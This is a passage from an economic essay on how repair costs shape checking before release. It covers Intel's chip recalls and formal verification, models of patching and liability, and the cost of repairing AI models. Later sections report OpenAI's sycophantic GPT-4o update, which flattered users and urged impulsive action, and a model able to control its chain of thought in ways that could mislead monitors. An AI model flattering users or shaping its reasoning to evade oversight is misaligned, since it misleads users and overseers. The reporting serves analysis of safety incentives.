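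A second Pentium fault shows how much a software fix can save. In 1997 people discovered that a short instruction sequence beginning with the bytes F0 0F would freeze the processor until someone restarted the computer. For most users that is a worse failure than a wrong tenth digit. But an operating system update could prevent it, so Intel did not have to exchange the chips.

### Cougar Point

In January 2011 Intel found a fault in Cougar Point, a support chip that connected its new Sandy Bridge processors to disks and other devices. After speaking to an Intel vice-president, Shimpi (2011) reported in *The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug* that one transistor, in the clock circuit for four of the six disk ports, received too high a voltage. The transistor leaked current, and the leak could grow with age until some of the ports stopped working. The chance of that over three years of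 normal use was at least 5%.

The repair was almost trivial. The transistor was left over from an earlier design and no longer had a purpose, so engineers cut off its voltage by changing the metal layers. A revision of the chip had introduced the problem, and only the revised version had gone to customers.

Computers with the faulty chip had been on sale for about three weeks when Intel announced the problem on 31 January. It estimated that repair and replacement would cost $700 million and expected to lose $300 million of revenue that quarter. Corrected chips shipped in February. In its next quarterly report, Intel (2011) lowered the repair estimate to $654 million.

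The lost revenue is the part of the bill that resembles the cost of a respin, because it came from stopping one version and starting another. Intel expected little effect on revenue for the full year, so in the earlier formula for delay, it expected to recover nearly all the delayed sales. If it had recovered none of them, it would have lost about $190 million in profit ($300 million of sales at its expected margin of 63%), less than a third of the repair bill. A complete set of masks at the 28 nm price, a little over $1 million, would be about 0.2% of $654 million, and this correction changed only the wiring, so it would not have needed a complete set.

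Most of the money went on reaching chips that had already shipped, because somebody had to collect each computer or board, swap the part and send it back. Shimpi divided Intel's first estimate by the roughly 8 million chipsets it had shipped and got $87.50 each, nearly the price of a motherboard. The Pentium charge works out at a similar $70 to $80 a chip if Intel met its goal of shipping 6 to 7 million.

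If Intel had found the Cougar Point fault in the laboratory, it would have needed only a few new masks and a short delay. Finding it after 8 million chips had shipped added more than half a billion dollars to the cost. Intel found the fault through quality checks it was still running after the launch. A company that wanted only to avoid respins would have had no reason to keep checking once production had started.

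Neither case shows that more functional verification would have paid for itself in general. Cougar Point's logic was correct, and no comparison with the specification would have exposed a transistor that wears out. The Pentium fault was a logic error, but it was one of 21 errata (known departures from the specification) that Intel listed for the processor in 1995, and the company didn't offer to replace everyone's chip over the other 20.

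### From testing to proof

Intel had worked on automated proof since about 1990, so the division bug did not start its interest in the subject. What changed afterwards was how much of a commercial processor the company tried to prove. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009), in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, give the history from inside the company:

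| Processor | Use of formal verification |
|---|---|
| Pentium Pro | a one-off research project on the floating-point circuits |
| Pentium 4 | part of product development, for floating-point and other arithmetic |
| Core 2 | nearly all the calculating circuits in the execution cluster |
| Core i7 | the main method of checking the whole execution cluster |

The execution cluster is the part of the processor that carries out calculations. On the Core i7, it handled more than 2,700 different microinstructions, the small steps into which a processor breaks each command. The team checked nearly all of them with symbolic simulation, which runs a model of the circuit on variables instead of particular ones and zeros. One run can then cover every possible input, such as all 2^160 pairs of 80-bit numbers for an addition. For harder operations, including division, engineers had to split the proof into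 steps.

Bentley describes what the change achieved on the Pentium 4. The team maintained more than 10,000 proofs and repeated them as the design changed. The proofs exposed over 100 bugs, of which about 20 would probably have survived every other check before tapeout. Two of those, in addition and multiplication, could have led to another recall. The multiplication bug affected about one in 5 × 10^20 random pairs of numbers. A processor trying a billion pairs a second would need about 16,000 years, on average, to hit it, so laboratory testing, which could help find the division bug, would not have helped with this one.

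On the Core i7, Kaivola and colleagues went further and dropped the usual coverage-driven random testing of the execution cluster. The work took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people at a time, roughly the size of an ordinary testing team. Three bugs still reached silicon, the fewest from any cluster on the chip, and Intel corrected them before production. At the $250,000 annual salary assumed earlier for a hypothetical team, the work would have cost about $5 million, or 1% of the Pentium charge.

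Intel's engineers connect this work with the recall. In *Formal Verification at Intel*, Harrison (2003) introduced the subject with the cost of the division bug and added that new products now reached large volumes much faster, so a similar fault would be in more computers before anyone noticed. In the undated note *Floating-point verification*, Harrison called the charge a "salutary lesson". These engineers are specialists in formal proof explaining why their field deserves money, and the Pentium is the obvious example for them to use.

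Where Intel used proof is better evidence of its motives. According to Kaivola and colleagues, projects had routinely chosen proof only where a missed fault would be visible and costly enough to justify the extra work. Testing, if done well, had already found most of the bugs, so a little proof found nothing new and a lot of it found only a few more. Proof looked like a poor investment by the usual measure of bugs found per engineer. It made sense only if catching a few of those bugs saved a great deal of money, as it would if it prevented a recall.

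### What simulation is for

Proof is a small part of how Intel checks a processor. Bentley wrote that proving the whole Pentium 4 correct was far beyond the tools of the time. Of the 7,855 bugs his colleagues recorded before tapeout, simulation found 5,809 and people reading the code found 1,554. Formal verification found some of the other 492, and several minor methods and a comparison of the code with the circuit diagrams found the rest.

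The three bugs that escaped from the Core i7's execution cluster had different causes. In one case, the formal specification was incomplete. In another, the team had not finished the relevant proof by tapeout. In the third, the cluster followed its agreed procedure for communicating with the memory cluster, but the procedure was wrong. Full-chip testing also caught two bugs that the proofs had missed. In *Formal Hardware Verification*, published fourteen years after his colleagues' Pentium 4 paper, Seger (2015) reported that Intel now routinely proved the complete execution cluster, but that the capacity of the tools was growing more slowly than the designs.

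Most checking before tapeout is therefore simulation, and the recall does not explain this well, because Intel was already simulating its designs before 1994. Kaivola and colleagues say simulation is meant to make a first chip healthy enough for engineers to continue their work on real silicon, which typically means the chip can start an operating system and run some useful software. They expected production to begin another 9 to 12 months later. Bentley was proud that the Pentium 4 had needed only 10 months.

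Like the companies that budget for respins, Intel used simulation to get a testable chip without losing months, not to avoid every later version. Simulation seems mainly to save time before launch, while proof seems mainly to prevent rare faults that customers would otherwise find.

### Other explanations

Chip designers also have advantages that would make thorough checking attractive almost regardless of what a failure costs. One is a precise specification. The international standard IEEE 754 has defined the results of basic floating-point arithmetic since 1985, and Harrison notes that this makes it unusually easy to say formally what a correct circuit should do. Without such a definition, designers couldn't prove a circuit correct. But eight years later Intel released a processor that violated the standard, so having a specification didn't make Intel check thoroughly enough.

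A good specification also made the failure more expensive. Ken Shoemaker, an engineer on the Pentium, suggested to Shirriff that customers were so angry because the bug was easy to reproduce. Anyone could type in the famous division and see a wrong answer, and Intel couldn't dispute that it was wrong. Specifications are much weaker outside arithmetic. The Core i7 team struggled to find precise documentation for many internal operations, and incorrect formal specifications accounted for three of the five bugs that its proofs missed. Respondents to the survey also blamed specifications for many respins.

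Another advantage is that machines can prove a lot about digital logic. Harrison cites this and the modular design of hardware as reasons why formal verification is more common in hardware than in software. Ease of proof explains Intel's choice of where to use formal verification better than cost does. In both the Pentium Pro and the Pentium 4, the memory cluster was the largest source of hardware bugs, at about 25%, and replacing chips because of a serious bug there would have been just as expensive. Yet the Pentium 4 team concentrated its proofs on floating-point arithmetic and instruction decoding. Bentley says these areas had let bugs through into released chips before, which is a reason based on cost, but he also says the team chose areas where proof could make a significant contribution. Symbolic simulation works well on self-contained calculations but much less well on control circuits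 whose parts depend on one another.

In software, Harrison found formal verification widespread only in a few safety-critical areas, such as aircraft systems. Developers of these systems can change a program without buying masks or using a factory, but, as at Intel, a failure in use would be extremely costly. This supports the view that the cost of failure matters more than the price of producing a corrected version, although aircraft regulators also require checks that developers might not otherwise choose to do.

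Independent tool vendors explain less of the early history. The Pentium 4 team used a prover from another group inside Intel. In a presentation for the tool vendor Cadence, Hanna (2015) credited big companies with pioneering formal methods and cited the Core i7 work as an example. A vendor has little reason to understate its own industry's part, so this is fairly good evidence that demand came first. Vendors probably matter more to smaller companies, which could not afford to write such tools themselves. Even so, the available tools have not made formal verification universal. KiranKumar, Seligman and colleagues (2022), writing from inside Intel's graphics business, still asked in *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream* why so few teams had adopted it.

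Customers' demands are harder to separate from cost because they largely determined it. Before the Pentium, some of Intel's 386 processors made mistakes in 32-bit multiplication under certain conditions. Intel marked the bad ones as suitable only for 16-bit software and sold them anyway, and people soon forgot the embarrassing headlines. Those flaws were as permanent as the Pentium's. By 1994 Intel was advertising its processors directly to the public, and its annual report for that year described the Pentium episode as a turning point, because PCs had become consumer products whose buyers expected more of them. The Pentium's division bug did little measurable harm to users, and Intel paid $475 million mainly because customers and IBM would not accept its first offer.

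Competitors could learn from Intel's recall without paying for one themselves. *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the Correctness of the Kernel* (Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann, March 1996) presented a machine-checked proof of the division algorithm in a processor from Intel's rival AMD. AMD had mocked the Pentium in advertisements that promised buyers they wouldn't have to double-check their maths. The paper appeared 15 months after Intel offered to replace every chip, which suggests a connection, but AMD may have had other reasons for the work.

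The history therefore supports the view that Intel paid for proof in its arithmetic circuits mainly because of the cost of replacing chips already in customers' computers. It gives almost no support to the idea that the price of masks was responsible. For chip checking as a whole, cost was one cause among several. The wish to avoid delay explains much of the simulation, and how much certainty money could buy depended on the specifications and on which logic could be proved. This evidence comes mainly from one very large company, which could absorb the price of a mask set more easily than most. The price of masks might well lead a start-up that could not afford a second set to check its chips rigorously.

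## How should the cost of repair change the amount of checking before release?

Intel's use of proof suggests that companies check more when a failure would cost them more, but it doesn't show how much more they check. A small model can show the relationship. Its numbers are invented, so only their pattern matters.

### A model of how much to check

Suppose that a firm is about to release a product with one serious fault in it. The firm spends v on checks, and the chance that the fault escapes them is e^(−kv), where k measures how effective the checks are. At k = 0.1 per $1 million, each further $1 million of checking removes about a tenth of the remaining risk. An escape costs the firm L, which includes the repair, lost sales and any compensation. The firm's expected total cost is

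v + L × e^(−kv)

The firm should keep checking until another dollar of checks saves only a dollar of expected loss. That extra dollar saves kL × e^(−kv), and setting this equal to 1 gives the best amount to spend:

v* = ln(kL) / k

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula applies when kL is above 1. Otherwise even the first dollar of checking costs more than it saves, so v* is zero and the firm does only the testing it needs to get the product running.

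For a chip, this example assumes L = $130 million, which could be $40 million for a mask set plus $90 million for a three-month delay if the earlier hypothetical chip with $1 billion in annual sales recovered 40% of the delayed sales. Release here means tapeout, so an escape includes a fault that engineers find in first silicon. For a product that the firm can patch cheaply, the example assumes L = $2 million. An escape in that product might also cause $500 million of external harm before the patch arrives, and the firm might bear none, some or all of it.

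| Product | k per $1 million | Cost of an escape to the firm | Best spending on checks | Chance of an escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 0.1 | $130 million | $25.6 million | 7.7% |
| Cheap patch, firm bears no external harm | 0.1 | $2 million | zero | 100% |
| Cheap patch, firm bears a tenth of it | 0.1 | $52 million | $16.5 million | 19% |
| Cheap patch, firm bears all of it | 0.1 | $502 million | $39.2 million | 2.0% |
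| Chip, weak checks | 0.005 | $130 million | zero | 100% |

The best level of spending rises only with the logarithm of the stake, L. Once a firm is checking at all, doubling L adds about $6.9 million to its budget, whether L goes from $20 million to $40 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. Doubling L also halves the chance of an escape, which is 1/(kL) at the best level of spending. The firm that bears all the external harm spends about 50% more than the chip company but is only about a quarter as likely to have an escape.

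Making the firm bear even a small share of the external harm also greatly reduces the total cost. This total, which includes the cost of the checks and all the expected harm, whoever suffers it, is $502 million if the firm bears none of the external harm, about $113 million if it bears a tenth, and about $49 million if it bears all of it.

When checks are weak, even a large potential loss may not justify any checking. At k = 0.005, $1 million of checking removes only half a percent of the risk, and no firm should check unless an escape would cost it more than $200 million. A firm that stood to lose $130 million should therefore do no checking. Even a firm that stood to lose $502 million would spend $184 million and still face a 40% chance of an escape. Such a firm needs better checking methods more than a stronger incentive.

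Better verification methods can raise or lower spending. As k improves from 0.005 to 0.02 and then to 0.1, the chip company's best budget rises from zero to about $48 million, then falls to $25.6 million. Even with the $48 million budget, the company has a 38% chance of an escape. A large verification budget may therefore reflect mediocre tools rather than a safe product.

Delay reduces what each dollar spent on checking achieves, just as a weak method does. If each $1 million of engineers' work also delays the release at a cost of $4 million, checking becomes five times as expensive and k falls from 0.1 to 0.02. Less than $10 million of the $48 million would then pay for checks, and the rest would be the cost of delay. A firm racing a rival should therefore check less than one with no competitors, even if an escape would cost them the same.

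Real products contain many faults. If there are N faults and each costs L separately, the best budget becomes ln(kNL)/k, and the average number of faults left is still 1/(kL), whatever N is. With 1,000 faults, the chip company would spend about $95 million and leave an average of 0.08. But the 2026 survey results implied about three serious bugs per chip at tapeout, so real checks must find much less per dollar than assumed here, or each extra bug must cost much less than $130 million. The second explanation is at least partly true, because one respin can correct several bugs.

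### How realistic is the formula?

The formula has diminishing returns because each $1 million removes the same fraction of a shrinking risk. Standard economic models of cybersecurity also assume diminishing returns, according to *Software Security Economics*, which looked for them in records of vulnerability fixes. Fix rates should decline if programmers are running out of easy vulnerabilities to fix, but the data did not show a decline.

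If returns do not diminish, the logarithm disappears. Suppose $40 million of checks would remove all the risk, and each dollar would remove an equal share. A firm would then spend the full $40 million if an escape cost more than that, and nothing if it cost less. Fix rates are an imperfect test of whether returns diminish, because programmers keep adding new code with new vulnerabilities, so checking a single finished version could still have diminishing returns.

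Returns may also diminish faster than the formula assumes, because different checks can miss the same faults. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, a paper on AI agents in hardware design, points out that several agents may share training data or a mistaken specification, so running one flawed check through all of them adds little confidence. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give the same warning about using AI to verify AI. Spending more on such checks would eventually stop reducing the risk.

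A firm also has to decide when to stop testing without knowing how much risk remains. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) offer a statistical way to decide this for AI systems in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Their method builds on the Good–Turing estimator, which uses the number of things seen exactly once to estimate the chance of seeing something new. If 20 of 1,000 test runs each showed a kind of failure that appeared in no other run, the chance that the next run will show a new kind is about 2%.

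An ordinary confidence limit on that estimate becomes unreliable if the developer keeps checking it and stops testing when it looks low enough. Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it. On records from real coding agents, their limit was tighter than a Good–Turing limit with a simple correction for repeated checks. The method estimates how likely unseen failures are but not how harmful they would be, which the developer still needs to know to choose a threshold. A low limit is also reassuring only if the tests resemble real use.

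### Sell first, patch later

In the small model, a patch is an expense that follows when a defect escapes checking. A software firm can also plan its patches and release early because of them. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a firm that chooses both when to release a product and how much to invest in fixing it afterwards.

Their result depends on patches having a fixed cost. Once programmers have written a patch, sending it to another customer costs almost nothing. A $2 million patch costs $2 per customer with a million customers and 20 cents with ten million. Repairing Intel's Cougar Point, however, cost nearly $90 a chip by Shimpi's estimate, and each additional chip Intel had sold added to the total.

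A software firm therefore has a reason to release a buggier product early and fix it later, when more customers can share the cost. Early release and investment in patching reinforce each other, because good patching reduces the losses from releasing early, and releasing early makes patches more useful. In the 2006 *Management Science* version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a software monopolist releases more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods with comparable costs, but invests more in support after the sale. The model formalizes the idea that cheap repair leads to less checking before release.

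In the same model, the monopolist software firm releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, so it does not check too little. This may be because patches have a fixed cost, and a monopolist's high price leaves it with fewer customers to spread that cost over. It also can't collect the full benefit people would get from having the software sooner. A planner who counted all those benefits would release earlier and patch more.

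Competition has the same effect. When Arora and colleagues added a second firm to their model, the firm with the more valuable product released it earlier than a monopolist would. The first version had more bugs, but customers got the product sooner and received better support.

### Learning from users

Releasing early also helps a firm find faults. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, explain that testers often can't reproduce the errors customers encounter, because they depend on how the software interacts with each customer's system. Automatic reports can capture the conditions in which an error occurred. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day by 2010. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, told customers in 2002 that error reports had helped the company eliminate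 more than half of all errors in Office XP.

August and Niculescu assume that people find bugs at a rate proportional to the number still hidden. That rate also depends on the firm's testers before release, and on the number of users and the share who agree to send reports afterward. If a user finds bugs at a thousandth of a tester's rate, a million reporting users find them as fast as a thousand testers. Early release also gives the product longer on the market before it becomes outdated, and perhaps the advantage of being first.

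However, users suffer from the bugs in the meantime, think worse of the firm and adopt the product more slowly. August and Niculescu make the loss of goodwill proportional to the number of remaining bugs and the number of users, so a bug does less damage if somebody finds it while few people have the product. But in some cases the firm should release later when users report more errors, possibly because reports cost money to process and a buggy product would generate many of them.

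Users are also slow to expose the last few faults. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (2026), a position paper on AI development, includes a simple model of this. A system starts with M errors. In each period one of them comes up at random, and if it is still there, the developer fixes it with probability p. The expected time to fix them all is

(M / p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

With 1,000 errors and p = 0.5, fixing them all takes about 15,000 periods. The developer fixes half the errors in about the first 1,400, but the last error alone takes an average of 2,000. The paper's alternative is to look for groups of related errors and fix each group together. If the 1,000 errors form 50 equal groups, the same formula gives about 900 periods, even if each attempt is only half as likely to succeed. That advantage depends on the errors having common causes. The formula also understates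 how long patching after release takes, because it treats every error as equally likely to come up. Errors that appear only in unusual conditions would take much longer to surface.

Learning from use is therefore most attractive when faults are common and mild, and dangerous when a single fault can do great harm. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper on regulation, compares learning by scaling up a technology with learning by waiting. Scaling up may spread something dangerous irreversibly, while waiting delays the benefits. The paper finds that a regulator who doesn't know how the firm learns gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive limit on how fast the technology may grow.

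A firm can slow its own release by starting with a small group of users. If a fault would do $500 million of harm among a million users, and harm is proportional to the number of users, it would do $500,000 of harm among the first thousand. The firm could then learn from a fault that its checks missed, at modest cost. But this fails for faults that one user can turn into a disaster, and for rare faults that a thousand users are unlikely to encounter.

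### When the vendor bears more of the cost

A vendor that bears more of the cost of defects may check less before release. *Patching the Cloud* (Choudhary and Zhang, 2015) compares software that customers run on their own computers with cloud software, which the vendor runs for them. The cloud vendor pays a larger share of the costs that defects cause, yet its best strategy is to release earlier, with more defects, and to patch a smaller proportion of them. It also earns a larger profit.

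One possible explanation is that customers' losses were already costing the vendor money. Suppose a defect in software on customers' own computers would cost them $30 million and the vendor $2 million. Customers who foresee this will pay $30 million less for the software, so the vendor's full loss is $32 million. If the vendor instead runs the software itself and can correct a single central copy, the defect might cost the vendor $15 million and customers $5 million, which makes the vendor's full loss $20 million. The vendor's direct share has risen from 6% to 75%, but because its full loss has fallen, its best spending on checks at k = 0.1 drops from $11.6 million to $6.9 million.

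If that is the reason, the result holds only if customers can judge the risk and the price reflects it. In *Patching the Cloud*, the cloud vendor may leave fewer defects after patching than would be best for society, so releasing earlier is not necessarily careless.

The price of repair also matters when the law makes a vendor pay for its customers' losses. In *The effect of liability and patch release on software security*, Kim, Chen and Mukhopadhyay (2011) compared such liability with patching for a monopolist vendor. They found that patches can improve security and benefit society whenever they are cheap for customers to install or for the vendor to develop. Whether liability helps depends heavily on how losses differ between customers.

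*Essays on Software Market* (Kim, 2007) shows why, using an earlier model without patches. Customers who bear their own losses pay less for insecure software, so the vendor gains by making it safer. If the vendor has to compensate them, they stop caring about security and the vendor considers only the compensation. In the model, the same attack hurts some customers more than others, but the vendor owes each the same amount. Suppose that every customer buys the software, and that even the least concerned would pay $2 to avoid a loss for which the vendor would owe $1. The vendor then chooses a level of security twice as high without liability as with it.

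The result reverses if customers badly underestimate the danger. In that example, liability improves security if customers think the loss is less than half its real size.

Kim also disagrees with Arora and colleagues about monopolists, though neither result applies to software in general. Without liability, Kim's monopolist provides less security than is best for society, because its price has to suit the customer who cares least about losses. Arora and colleagues' monopolist seems too cautious because people benefit from getting software sooner. Kim's model leaves out this benefit because it has no release date.

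Customers can make a firm check more even when patches are cheap. Microsoft, for example, stopped developing new Windows features during February and March 2002 to concentrate on security, according to Kim. Kim attributes such efforts by leading vendors to possible liability and to customers who had become more aware of security.

### Harm to people who are not customers

Customers can punish a careless vendor by paying less or buying elsewhere, but other people harmed by its software can't. On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit much of the north-eastern United States and parts of Canada. Kim notes that investigators thought a software failure at one Ohio electricity company might have contributed significantly. Most of the people who lost power had not bought that software, so their losses could not lower its price. Computer worms create a similar problem, since an infected machine can attack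 machines whose owners chose different software.

These economic models are about vendors and their customers, so their conclusions about what is best for society may not hold when much of the harm falls on others. A monopolist that releases too late from its customers' point of view could be releasing too early for everyone else. A quick patch doesn't remove this problem, because it prevents further harm without undoing the harm already done, and the firm still counts only its own losses.

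Catalini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for firms that deploy AI agents. In their model, a firm chooses its verification budget to minimise the sum of that budget and the cost to the firm of unverified work. That cost depends on how much of the risk the firm bears, whether through courts, insurance, disclosure rules or its reputation. The best budget rises with the firm's share of the risk and with the number of agents. It falls as the agents become better aligned with people's intentions, because unchecked work then does less damage. As the firm's share of the risk approaches zero, its verification budget falls towards the minimum.

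This is the same behaviour as in the small model, where spending stops once kL falls to 1. Both models assume that a firm checks only to save itself money, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Engineers may also check because of professional standards or concern for other people, and neither model includes those motives.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a model of firms that use AI and risk security breaches, writes the total damage from a breach as

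(1 + e) × p × L

where p is the chance of a breach, L is the firm's own loss and e is the harm to others for each dollar the firm loses. The cheaply patched product above has an e of 250, since its maker loses $2 million while others lose $500 million. A firm that ignores e may use more AI than is best for society. A regulator could limit how much AI the firm uses, but if it could not also control how well the firm defended itself, it would have to make the limit stricter.

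### What makes a respin effective as an incentive

Wang argues that the distinction between hardware and software is relative, since safety-critical software can be costly to deploy and engineers can often return an FPGA to an earlier design. How reversible a decision is and how much it costs to observe a failure matter more. Incentives are not tied to that distinction either. A respin influences a company because of how the company incurs the cost, and it could incur other kinds of cost in the same way.

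A company that finds a serious fault in first silicon and can't work around it has to buy new masks and wait for the factory. The company that decided how much to check bears this cost, and no customer has to complain or court decide who was responsible. The cost comes within months, when the managers who approved the tapeout are probably still in charge, and before customers have the chip and the public is harmed.

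A cost that comes late, or may never come, justifies less checking. Suppose the firm in the small model has a 20% chance of having to pay for the $500 million of external harm, and would pay five years later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, this expected cost has a present value of about $62 million. Together with the $2 million patch, it justifies $18.6 million of checks, less than half of the $39.2 million the firm would spend if it were certain to pay at once.

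The Pentium recall was far less predictable than a respin, since Intel offered to replace every chip only after bad publicity and IBM's decision to stop shipments. But the recall seems to have changed Intel's methods more than respins did, because it cost far more. The cost of a respin is a reliable incentive to check a design carefully, though it can be a small incentive for a large company.

For the cost of a respin to encourage checking, it also has to depend on how much the company checks. A serious fault will certainly lead to a respin, but a company that expects one however much it checks gains little from trying to avoid it. Since 95% of respondents in the 2026 survey reported at least one respin, many companies may be in that position. Their incentive to check comes from the third or fourth pass through the factory, which better checking might still prevent.

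After tapeout, the cost of a respin can discourage care. A company that finds a fault in first silicon can avoid buying new masks by deciding the fault is trivial or working around it in software. If the laboratory misses a fault, the company pays nothing for a respin before launch, however much harm the chip later does.

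## What does it cost to repair an AI model already in use?

The $2 million patch cost in the small model was invented. Real repairs to an AI model range from a few hours of an engineer's time to months of computing that cost several times as much as a mask set. The cost depends mainly on whether the developer has to change the model's weights and, if so, how much training it has to repeat.

### Repairs from a new prompt to a new model

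The quickest repair is a new system prompt, which needs no further training. But a prompt only makes some responses more likely than others, so it can't guarantee that the bad behaviour stops. Users can also sometimes get the model to ignore the prompt.

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that inspects what users send or what the main model writes and blocks anything it classes as harmful. Adding one is quick, but the developer has to pay for it as long as it runs. The closest thing to a public price is a figure for OpenAI's monitoring of its own models during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output. Detectors that need little computing power inspect the model's internal activity for every token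 (a word or part of a word) it produces, and pass suspicious cases to larger systems that need more.

At that rate, a developer that spent $1 billion a year running a model would spend another $200 million a year monitoring it, the price of five 3 nm mask sets. A repair that is quick to install can therefore be expensive to maintain. A filter on ordinary conversations could be much cheaper, because it wouldn't have to investigate long sequences of actions.

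A rollback returns users to an earlier version of the model. It works only if the developer kept that version and the fault came from a later update. It also undoes any improvements that update made.

Further post-training changes the weights themselves and is routine for a large developer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in the year after its launch, and each involved new post-training. OpenAI did not give their cost. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in a September 2025 paper in *Nature* that it had spent about $294,000 on computing to turn an existing base model into R1, which reasons in writing before it answers. The work took less than two weeks of running time on 512 chips. It gave the model a new ability, so correcting a single fault might cost less. But the largest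 American developers run post-training on a much bigger scale, and theirs probably costs many times as much.

The most expensive repair is to pretrain a new model, which might be necessary if the fault came from the original training data. Published training costs vary widely. DeepSeek put the full training of V3, the model underneath R1, at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 estimated $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

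If a mask set costs $40 million, these figures equal about a seventh of a set, roughly one set, and a little over four sets. All three models date from 2024, and the largest training runs have almost certainly become more expensive since. A hypothetical run using 100,000 chips for 90 days, at $2 per chip per hour, would cost $432 million, or nearly eleven mask sets.

A full retraining can therefore cost far more than a respin, but a developer seldom has to retrain a model just to correct a fault. A chip company whose first silicon doesn't work has nothing to sell until the respin is finished. An AI developer can usually keep its current model in service, suppress the fault with a new prompt or a filter, and try to prevent it in the next model. Since the developer was going to train that model anyway, the repair adds little cost. A large chip maker that has already budgeted for a respin is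 in a similar position, except that it can't sell the chip in the meantime.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a faulty GPT-4o update shows how quickly these repairs can work. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

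OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It monitored the early results over the weekend and by Sunday could see there was a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it said reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. The first repair therefore came about two days after the release was complete, and the rollback was finished about four days after.

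The fault had come from post-training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

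An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points, so training favours it. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and the model learns to flatter even though neither signal has changed.

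OpenAI had checked the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. But people often like flattery, so a test of user approval was badly suited to finding this fault. The reward signal that had helped cause the problem had the same weakness.

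Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who tried the model by hand, came closer to finding the problem. They said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results from users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) also considered letting the measurements overrule the testers to be the company's biggest mistake.

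OpenAI did not say what the rollback cost. The direct expense was probably small compared with that of a mask set, since it was mainly engineers' time and the loss of an update that was also meant to improve the model's use of memory and recent information. But the faulty version may have reached a great many people. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If only a tenth of them talked to the faulty version, it reached 50 million people in a few days.

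The update was itself a redeployment. Because a new version was cheap to release, OpenAI could correct the fault in a day, but it could also introduce one just as quickly, through a change it had expected to be fairly subtle. Intel likewise introduced the faulty transistor in Cougar Point when it revised the chip. A developer that changes its model every few months takes this risk far more often than a company that sends a chip to the factory every year or two.

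Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the numbers looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions early. A fault that was cheap to reverse thus led the company to commit to more checking, although it wrote that some subtle problems would still be found only once people used the model.

### Copies that nobody can recall

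All of these repairs work only if the model runs on machines the developer controls. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't delete the old one from other people's computers. Whoever runs a copy can also leave out the developer's system prompt and filters.

How much this matters depends on who wants the fault corrected. If an open-weight model makes mistakes in arithmetic, most users will be glad to install a better version, and the repair costs the developer little more than fixing a model that runs on its own servers. But if the model helps people carry out attacks, those who want that help will keep the old version, and the repair won't stop them.

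Theft of a model's weights has the same effect. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum, and the copies kept spreading despite requests to remove them.

Copied weights are harder to recall than a Pentium. Intel could offer to replace every flawed processor, at a cost of $475 million, but no sum of money would let a developer collect every copy of a model. This could be a reason to test an open-weight model more heavily before publishing it, though it doesn't show that developers do so.

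### Harm before anyone notices

Even where a developer controls every copy, the harm from a fault grows until the repair is in place. If the fault does h dollars of harm a day, the total is roughly

harm = h × (time to notice + time to repair)

Cheap redeployment shortens the time it takes to repair a fault, but not the time it takes to notice one. If it cuts repair time from ten days to one, users are exposed to a conspicuous fault that the developer notices after two days for three days instead of twelve, a reduction of 75%. For a fault that takes 60 days to notice, exposure falls from 70 days to 61, a reduction of only 13%. Fast repair therefore helps most with faults like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which users noticed and talked about, and much less with faults that are hard to see.

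Some faults go unnoticed because nobody has yet devised a test for them. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, Cheng (2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is unusually good at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Developers read the chain of thought to look for bad intentions, and a model that can control it could mislead them. Nobody knew how strong this ability was when the model came out, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

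### Repairs that hide the fault

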